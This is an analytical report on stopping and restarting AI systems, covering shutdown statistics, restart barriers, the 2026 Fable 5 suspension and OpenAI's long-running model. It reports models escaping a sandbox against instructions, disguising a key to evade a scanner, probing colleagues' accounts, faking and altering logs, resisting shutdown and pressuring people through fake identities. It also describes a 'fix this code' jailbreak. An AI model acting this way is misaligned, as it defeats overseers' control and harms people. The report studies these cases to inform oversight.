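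Automation could shorten the time it takes to decide on a shutdown. OpenAI is working on infrastructure to end an evaluation if paged staff do not respond within a short time, and its stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The company told House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar's reply dates the letter to 31 August, while The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates it to 2 September, the day Casar's office published it. Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic for fuller answers by 15 September, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security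 Lapses* (2026).

An automatic stop could prevent the 20-minute harm if the monitor detected it early enough. It would also act on false alarms that a person might have dismissed, so it is easiest to justify where an unnecessary stop does little damage. An interrupted evaluation can usually be run again, but people may die if an emergency service is interrupted.

### How often harmful systems have been stopped

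Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI, for what, if anything, had stopped each system and whether a stop would have been feasible. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements under written rules and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

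Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80 per cent). In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34 cases, and a technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

Perez classified none of the incidents as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, someone had a means of stopping it and did not use it. In the other 632, something necessary was missing, and Perez distinguished cases where nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require a stop from cases where someone would first have had to build the technology to stop the system.

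| Type of harm or system | Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| Agentic systems, any harm | 35 | 14% | 86% |

The last row overlaps with the others and covers only 35 agentic cases. The technology was missing in 30 of them, but 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The result is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to stop an agent running in a data centre. The physical category is also broader than it sounds, because 18 of its 51 cases of missing technology involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly after self-harm or bad medical advice.

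The database includes only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm may never be recorded in it, so the 80 per cent figure does not mean that four out of five attempts to stop an AI system fail. Perez acknowledges this and adds that the database favours recent and highly visible harms. He recorded whether a stop occurred but not how long it took, so his results cannot show how many stops met the timing condition.

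The classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Some agreement would occur by chance, since most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification in five.

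The division between missing authority and missing technology is the finding that matters most for policy, but he has no agreement figure for it. One of his rules classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a problem of missing authority, even though he also recorded that screening such content reliably in advance is not technically feasible. Giving that obstacle more weight would move many cases to missing technology. The breakdown by harm and autonomy was exploratory and was not among his preregistered hypotheses.

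His definition of a stop is also a problem. He excludes a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots days after one ran into a child, because the harm was already over, but includes Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Both measures came too late for the victim but could have prevented another accident. The 80 per cent figure would fall under a broader definition and rise under a stricter one.

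### What shutdown readiness requires

Shutdown readiness is an operator's tested ability to stop a system quickly, completely and without dangerous side effects. It first requires someone with the authority to act. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI companies' published safety frameworks and other public sources, and found that these named someone who could expand a deployment but no one who could pause, restrict or reroute a system. The companies may have such people without saying so. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve their return.

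A working switch and the authority to use it are not enough if people hesitate. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and was choked by his shirt as it tightened. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. An employee then pressed it, and the man died ten days later. Staff at an AI company have a harder decision, because the danger is less visible and a mistaken stop may interrupt work for thousands of customers.

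Operators can find such hesitation before an emergency by running drills. A useful drill would send staff a realistic alert without warning and separately measure how long they take to detect the problem, decide to stop the system and carry out the stop. An hour after the stop, someone would check for surviving sessions, scheduled jobs, valid credentials and resellers still serving the model. The operator could then compare its slowest result with the shortest time in which it expects the system could cause harm. It would need to repeat the drill, since Carlucci and colleagues warn that routine work can gradually weaken once-effective safeguards.

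Operators also need to practice switching to a fallback. An operator can move its critical users to the fallback for an hour while the main system is still working, and switch them back if something goes wrong. This may reveal that a hospital's software works with only one version of the model, or that the fallback cannot handle the extra traffic.

Operators also need to be able to stop one agent without stopping everything. That is easier if each agent has its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Before July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the package service, so revoking it would have cut them all off. With separate credentials, staff could have blocked one suspect agent and let the others continue, which makes an early stop less disruptive. For wider problems, OpenAI is building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by agent,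 workload or task.

Stopping a system cannot depend on the model's cooperation, because some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. Training a model to accept being stopped may help, but the operator also needs controls that work if the training fails, such as the ability to cut off the model's computing power or network connection. *Beyond Training* finds that further training can remove controls built into a model, while controls on the platform that runs it can survive.

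The records that people use to decide whether to stop a system also need protection. According to Casar, investigators of the July attack found that agents had faked records of their tool use and tried to alter logs to avoid detection. An operator can keep its logs on a separate system where agents have no permission to change them. OpenAI now places high-risk workloads behind two independent layers of network controls.

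## What makes a stopped system slow or hard to restart?

Even after a fast and complete stop, the operator still has the weights, the software and usually the computers. Restarting the system is therefore about as easy as stopping it, unless someone has deliberately made restarting harder.

### Why a service can return in minutes

A restart is quickest when the operator just has to reverse a setting. If the operator has only set its servers to reject requests, the model is still in the chips' memory, and service resumes once the new setting reaches every server. If the operator has also shut the model down, the operator has to reload the model's weights. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) timed the start-up of several popular models. Start-up took about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, about 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion, and about 300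 seconds for those with more than 400 billion.

Much of the time a model takes to start goes on work that doesn't depend on the size of its weights. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model took 74.3 seconds to start on a server that had never run it, and loading the weights took only 6.9 seconds. Most of the rest went on starting programs, compiling code for the chips and working out how much memory to set aside. A commercial service runs many copies of a model, but they can load at the same time, so the whole service could plausibly return within minutes.

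Companies want start-up to be even faster, because they use the same procedure to add capacity when demand rises and to recover from crashes. Yuan and colleagues cut start-up time by a factor of up to 7.2. An operator that wants a long restart delay therefore has to build it deliberately, while its engineers work to shorten ordinary start-ups.

### What would lengthen a restart

The table lists ways to do this. The loading time in the first row is based on the measurements above, and the other times are rough estimates.

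| Barrier | Who could undo it | Likely delay | Technical or only a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service switched off by a setting | One engineer with the right permissions | Seconds if the model is still loaded, otherwise minutes | Technical, but trivial to reverse |
| Approval by several independent people | The approvers, or whoever can replace them | Minutes to a day | A rule, unless the servers cannot load the model without the approvers' digital signatures |
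| Split encryption key | Enough key-holders acting together | Hours to days | Technical, if no unencrypted copy exists |
| Weights moved to offline storage | Whoever controls the storage site | Hours to two days | Technical, if no online copy remains |
| Computing capacity released to other work | The owner, by interrupting that work or renting other chips | Minutes for the owner's own chips; days or weeks if other firms have them under contract | Technical where chips are scarce, otherwise a matter of contract |
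| Compulsory re-testing | Whoever imposed the requirement | Days to weeks | A rule |
| Staged return to small groups | Whoever controls the access settings | None for the first group; days to weeks for everyone else | A rule |

The last column matters because a company can ignore its own rules. A company that follows its re-testing rule may take three weeks to restart a system, but if it decides to ignore the rule, it can restart in a few minutes. Rules are better at preventing hasty restarts than at stopping a company that is determined to restart. For example, a required second opinion might have helped before OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026, because nobody was trying to evade a safeguard by restarting.

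Some companies already use parts of these barriers to prevent theft. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to model weights, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving people access only while they need it. For a suspended model, that would mean removing almost everyone's access until the suspension ends.

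Encryption can make the approval of several people a technical requirement. RAND, an American research organisation, lists encrypting stored weights as a security measure. An operator can divide the decryption key so that no one person has it. Suppose the key is the number 7. The operator draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each of five people a different point on it, such as (1, 10) or (2, 13). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person learns nothing from a single point, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, the operator uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

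The protection lasts only until the key-holders combine their shares. Whoever runs the computers may then be able to save an unencrypted copy of the weights and never need the key-holders again. Cryptographic methods can avoid this by keeping a model divided even while it runs. In the schemes that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes, each party holds a share of every parameter, or a private key that the others lack, and the model produces answers only if all of them take part. However, *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) ruled out such encrypted computation for training large networks because of its "prohibitive overhead", and proposed giving each party a different part of the network instead.

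Offline storage delays a restart mainly because the model's weights have to be transported and copied. A model with 405 billion parameters at 16 bits each fills about 810 gigabytes. Copying it over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take about 22.5 hours. Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, to slow down thieves. An owner could get around its own limit by raising it or carrying the drives to the data centre.

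These delays can overlap. Key-holders can travel while engineers fetch the drives and reclaim chips, so the total delay may be only as long as the slowest task. Re-testing conflicts with the other barriers because testers have to run the model. The key-holders must unlock it for the tests, preferably on isolated computers that the testers cannot copy it from.

### Chips that need permission to run

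All the barriers so far rely on somebody keeping the weights away from working chips. Another approach is to make the chips unusable without permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

A block has a usage allowance, a counter that falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the counter reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip and the chip's calculations fail. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number that it has almost certainly never used before. The chip's owner sends this number to an authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of countries. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, called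 a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance. The owner cannot reuse an old licence, because it matches only the old number.

A chip built to Petrie's design stops when its allowance runs out, which happens if renewal fails for any reason. An ordinary remote off-switch, by contrast, depends on a message reaching the chip, so an owner could defeat it by unplugging the network cable. In Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so if someone cut the power to a data centre, its chips would stay unusable until the authoriser issued new licences.

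This makes the design better at preventing a restart than at stopping a system quickly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down legitimate users. An owner with a fresh licence could therefore keep running for days after the authoriser stopped renewing it. Since the counter falls with use, a chip that sits idle with the power on would apparently keep its remaining allowance. A suspension would need to include a power cut to clear it.

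The basic design also licenses chips regardless of which model they run, so an owner with valid licences for other work could load the suspended model onto the same chips. The licence would have to cover only specified weights to keep one model offline while the rest of the data centre operates. Petrie leaves this kind of licence to future work.

A gentler variant slows unlicensed chips instead of stopping them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a RAND scheme in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. That would ruin most commercial services. But 10,000 slowed chips would still have the total computing power of 100 normal ones, which could be enough to run a dangerous model slowly for a few people.

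### What nobody has shown yet

Chips that unlock features by licence already exist, and Ansari notes that RAND likened its scheme to one commercial example, Intel On Demand. Nobody has shown that such a lock would hold against a well-funded owner with physical possession of the chips and a strong reason to break it. Petrie proposes giving each chip many redundant security blocks, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of a leading Nvidia chip. He designed mainly against a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, and treats a government openly attacking its own chips as a harder case.

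Ansari places hardware off-switches in a category for technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. He cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this sort of mechanism, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. On those figures, a programme begun in April 2026, when he was writing, would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, an owner could run a suspended model on older chips.

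A fault in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work, and anyone who destroyed all the authoriser's keys would permanently disable the chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes the idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber writes for the company that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches". American lawmakers seem to have accepted at least some of this objection. The proposed Chip Security Act would make companies verify where their chips are, but it explicitly rules out requiring kill switches, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill.

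Cruder methods are closer to use. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the tools governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development and use. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They grade each tool's technological readiness, from "low" (no functional prototype exists) to "high" (no technological hurdle remains).

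Restrictions built into chips and restrictions in software both get low grades, and the software ones may also be easier to subvert. Restrictions applied to a whole data centre, regular inspections, and continuous monitoring by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras all get high grades. Security for model weights is in between. Barnett and colleagues call the grades preliminary, and a tool that needs no new technology may still be politically impossible. But judging by these grades, inspectors and locked data centres are a better way to enforce a suspension than licensed chips, for the next few years at least.

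Barnett and colleagues also distinguish restrictions on training from restrictions on inference. Limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists, so governments have to control the computers that could run it. They want a halt to be reversible "once safety is assured", but they say much more about how to impose one than about how to end it.

### How long a delay has to be

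Inspectors and cameras matter because a delay does nothing by itself to prevent an improper restart. It gives other people time to prevent it. To keep the system from running at all, the delay has to satisfy:

restart delay > detection time + intervention time

Detection time runs from when the restart begins until someone outside notices. Intervention time runs from then until they have stopped it, assuming they have the legal authority to do so. Proposals to take nuclear missiles off high alert use similar reasoning.

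Suppose outsiders need a day to detect that a restart has begun and another day to intervene. If the restart takes ten minutes, the system will run for 47 hours and 50 minutes before they stop it. If the restart takes 72 hours, they can stop it a day before the system starts running. A ten-hour restart would help much less, because the system would still run for 38 hours.

The calculation assumes that outsiders can see the restart from its first step. Often they could not, and then only the delay remaining after the first visible step counts.

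| Restart delay | When outsiders could first see it | When they stop it | How long the system runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | At the start | Hour 48 | 47 hours 50 minutes |
| 72 hours | At the start | Hour 48 | It never runs |
| 72 hours | At hour 40 | Hour 88 | 16 hours |
| 72 hours | Only once the system is running | Hour 120 | 48 hours |

In the last row, the 72-hour delay does not help outsiders. The system runs for two days before outsiders stop it, ten minutes longer than with the ten-minute restart. A slow restart therefore inconveniences the operator and protects no one else if the operator keeps the preparations private.

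A restart is easier to detect if the suspended model's chips have stood idle, because starting them again raises the data centre's power use, which is already metered. If the operator has released the chips to other work, power use may already be high, and switching some of them back to the suspended model might change it very little. Releasing chips can therefore make a restart both slower and harder to detect. Ansari adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Cloud companies' billing records are more informative, but they don't cover an owner's private data centre.

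A safe delay also has to allow for unusually slow detection. If detection usually takes a day but sometimes takes 60 hours, outsiders would sometimes need 84 hours, and a 72-hour delay would be 12 hours too short.

The condition is easier to meet for slow harms, because outsiders have both the restart delay and the time the system must run before it causes harm. In the pathogen example described earlier, a novice needed the assistant's help for at least two weeks, so stopping an improper restart after two days would probably be soon enough even if the restart took ten minutes. If an agent can copy and publish a database in 20 minutes, the restart delay has to provide almost all the time outsiders need.

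### If the owner holds every lock

The main objection to all these barriers is that the company or government that sets them up can usually remove them. A company losing customers to a rival could shorten its re-testing or replace a reluctant approver. An army that wanted the model for a war would have a stronger motive, and fewer people would be able to refuse it. *Beyond Training* rates none of its twenty controls as adequate against a highly capable state that serves the model itself, and it rates seventeen of them, including the off-switch, as outright inadequate.

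Advocates of restart barriers can reply that outside parties should control some of the locks. If the owner needs a key share from an outside body, it has to persuade, coerce or steal from that body before it can decrypt the weights. Asking for the share also reveals that the owner plans to restart. In the 48-hour example, detection would then take almost no time, so a delay of slightly over a day would be enough. Petrie similarly suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue chip licences. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) goes further, describing chips that would enforce rules set by a multilateral process, with no feasible way to bypass them.

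How much it helps to require several key-holders for a restart depends on how independently they decide. Suppose each holder has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to pressure. If the owner needs three out of five holders, and each decides independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 16 per cent. If all five work for the same company and fear the same chief executive, they may give in together, which would bring the chance back close to 30 per cent. Holders in different countries would be harder to coerce together. However, if each holder is more likely than not to give in, requiring three out of five makes an improper restart more likely than relying on one.

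Outside holders can also block a restart that ought to happen. If a restart requires three of five shares, the owner can restart the system without two holders who are ill or unreachable, but any three holders can block it by refusing for their own reasons. Ansari finds no prototype of a comparable scheme for approving training runs, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an unsolved problem. He also expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets a foreign authority disable their chips.

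An owner might also have made an unencrypted copy of the weights before handing out the key shares, and nobody can prove that no such copy exists. The owner would still need chips to run the copy and staff willing to keep quiet. A company could hardly sell the model to the public again without being noticed, but a military user would not need to make its use public.

Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. By that standard, outside locks are worth having if breaking them is expensive and likely to be noticed. They offer more protection against a company that depends on customers and regulators than against a government that is willing to be caught.

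## Were suspended AI systems safer when they returned?

In 2026, developers took several AI systems offline, changed them and put them back into use. These cases provide a first check on the reasoning so far, but a weak one, because most of the evidence about how the systems behaved comes from the companies that own them.

### Three days in public, eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving trusted organisations access for defensive cybersecurity.

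Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US Treasury Secretary (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. At least four of the nine hours between the call and the loss of access were spent disputing whether to stop, and a faster off switch would not have shortened that dispute.

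The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not mention a shutdown, but officials apparently wanted the withdrawal from all users that followed. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him on a call that evening that the order meant the company could not have the model out.

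The models returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The public had been without Fable 5 for about eighteen days, after using it for little more than three. When it returned, Anthropic was still working to restore it on other companies' cloud platforms and to widen access to Mythos 5.

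### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 declined to do a security review but complied when told to "fix this code". In several manual steps, the researchers then turned the results into scripts that test whether the fixes work. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

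Anthropic agrees that the work was routine but does call it a bypass. It says that Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic concludes that the technique did not give access to any capability unique to Mythos-class models.

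That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test, which shows only that Amazon's examples needed no special ability. Someone might use the same wording on software whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. An attacker could ask Fable 5 to fix another company's code, compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and then exploit it. thezvi doubts that this would help an attacker much and proposes a way to check. Testers would take unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that weaker models had missed. One person would attack it using Fable 5 and the reported technique, and others would use the weaker models. If the first person did no better than the others, the bypass added no danger.

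More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. Moussouris writes that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so their objection is weaker evidence about the bypass than her own view. However, she got the report from one party to the dispute.

The government gave several reasons, and only some concerned the bypass. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 12 June, wrote of a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) reports that other officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. thezvi replies that the testing process in that order was not due to be in place until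 31 July. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) conducts such evaluations. If CAISI found a danger that Anthropic's tests missed, its findings would matter more than anything the company has published. Kessler described no such findings at the hearing.

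### What changed before the return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, it says, the model may still give information, but too little to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, much as Moussouris had warned any fix would.

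Even with a block rate of 99 per cent, a persistent attacker may get through. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic might notice an account that keeps trying. The 99 per cent figure also applies to only one technique. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which appeared during the suspension, tested both models with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapt after each refusal. A classifier trained on one known technique may therefore do little to stop an attacker who keeps changing methods.

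As before the suspension, Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model, in this case Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the flaws described in Amazon's report and write the same exploit, so a user could get the blocked help from it unless its own safeguards intervene. Falling back to a weaker model makes sense if the purpose is to withhold only what weaker models cannot do, but according to Anthropic's evidence, the new classifier blocks help that Opus 4.8 can also provide.

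Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Reuters saw. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic says it will also give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and have a team watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. It is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

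Most of these promises apply to future releases or jailbreaks. They may shorten the next dispute, but they did not make Fable 5 harder to misuse on 1 July. They also do little to address the fear in Lutnick's first letter, because a classifier that checks requests does not reveal whether a user works for a foreign army. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick still explained the withdrawal of the controls by citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

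The best sign that the returned system was well protected is Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of the government's view. It also applies to the safeguards that were in place when the government ordered the models offline, so it is better evidence that Fable 5 was well protected throughout than that its protection improved.

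0DIN, a group that tests AI models for jailbreaks, had started an independent count of working jailbreaks before the suspension. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the testing short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. Running the same jailbreaks on the returned model would be a simple way to check for improvement, but it would miss jailbreaks that nobody knew about in June.

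On 4 July, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relayed a security researcher's claim on social media to have bypassed the model's safeguards again. The outlet attributed the story to online rumours. Such claims need care because people use the word "jailbreak" for different things. Before the suspension, Anthropic had rejected another researcher's claim, telling SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals and had not affected the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses.

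In August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a different kind of problem. Agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos model created fake online identities to press people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project, according to a news report on the website of Representative Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). No user had to bypass a safeguard for this to happen, so a classifier that screens users' requests does not address it. A repair can therefore work as intended and still leave the same underlying model dangerous in another way.

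### What the suspension added

Anthropic did not need to take Fable 5 offline to add the classifier. A developer can train a classifier separately, on examples of the bypass, and attach it to a running service. CAISI could have tested the result on a private copy. Officials seem to have accepted this, since they first demanded that Anthropic either fix the bypass or remove the models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

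It is less certain that Anthropic would have chosen to build the classifier without the order. On 12 June, it described the jailbreaks it had seen as harmless or minor, and it already knew that users found its safeguards too broad. A company with that view has little reason to add a filter that interrupts more of its customers' ordinary work. The order changed its incentives, because Anthropic could not offer its best product until it reached an agreement. But a credible threat to suspend the models a week later might have had the same effect. The case is decent evidence that outside pressure can speed up a repair, but weaker evidence that the system has to be offline for the pressure to work.

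The suspension also prevented 18 days of exposure, but how much risk that avoided depends on who is right about the bypass. If weaker models could produce everything Amazon got from Fable 5, as Anthropic says, another 18 days online would have added almost no danger from this technique. Blocking the technique would also have removed almost none, so Anthropic cannot easily claim that the fix made Fable 5 much safer. If the technique could have exposed abilities unique to Mythos-class models, both the suspension and the classifier reduced risk more than they would have if Anthropic were right.

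There may also have been worse bypasses that nobody had found after three days. The suspension temporarily prevented people from using them, but it also stopped people like Hall from looking for them. Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5 only when the model was about to return.

GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's other models remained available throughout the suspension, so nearly all of the risk from the tasks in Amazon's report could have moved to them. Attackers had fewer substitutes for the hardest cyberattacks, particularly after OpenAI agreed in late June, at the government's request, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. But Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block those attacks, so suspending it made a difference to them only if a serious bypass existed. Legitimate customers did start to move. Alex Stamos,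 a security expert quoted by thezvi, said that companies were signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers and installing open-weight models.

The suspension of Mythos 5 is harder to justify on these grounds. Its users were vetted organisations that already had access to most of what the bypass would have unlocked, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Fear of foreign military use might have been a reason, since some approved partners were overseas. Herrera and Nolan report that officials suspected one of these partners, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China, but Anthropic had cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request weeks earlier.

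### OpenAI's long-running model

In the first half of 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI voluntarily suspended a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had used the model to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff were using it when it began to do things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of them.

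In the first, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its work.

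In the second, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked it after detecting a digital key in its code. The model then split the key into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole key never appeared in the scanned code. It wrote in its reasoning that this was meant to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, which earlier training had not done well. It built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because steps that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to check it. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

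OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This is better evidence than Anthropic offered, because OpenAI compared the same situations with and without the repair. But OpenAI published no counts. The replayed situations also came from the same run of failures that guided the repair, so the safeguards might do worse on a new kind of failure. OpenAI acknowledges that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. OpenAI's idea of low severity is also debatable. In one missed case, the model tried to log in to other employees' computing environments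 without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to end every program it had permission to end, and only a time-out prevented the command from running.

This suspension was easier to justify than Fable 5's. Part of the repair changed the model's training, which takes longer than adding a filter. Few people lost access, and moving them to an earlier model would have lowered the risk, since earlier models gave up at obstacles that this one worked around. OpenAI could still have kept the model running with staff watching every session, but that would have made it much less useful.

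The repair protected only the setting where OpenAI installed it. The long-running model was already back in use when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI traced the attack to those agents on the same day it published its account of the model's successful return. It later explained that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered all training and testing in which models use tools.

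### Pauses in training and testing

The next group of pauses involved models still in training or testing, so the public did not lose access to anything. These pauses are relevant because they followed the same pattern of stopping, repairing and resuming, and because a model can do harm before its release, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

OpenAI describes its response to that attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

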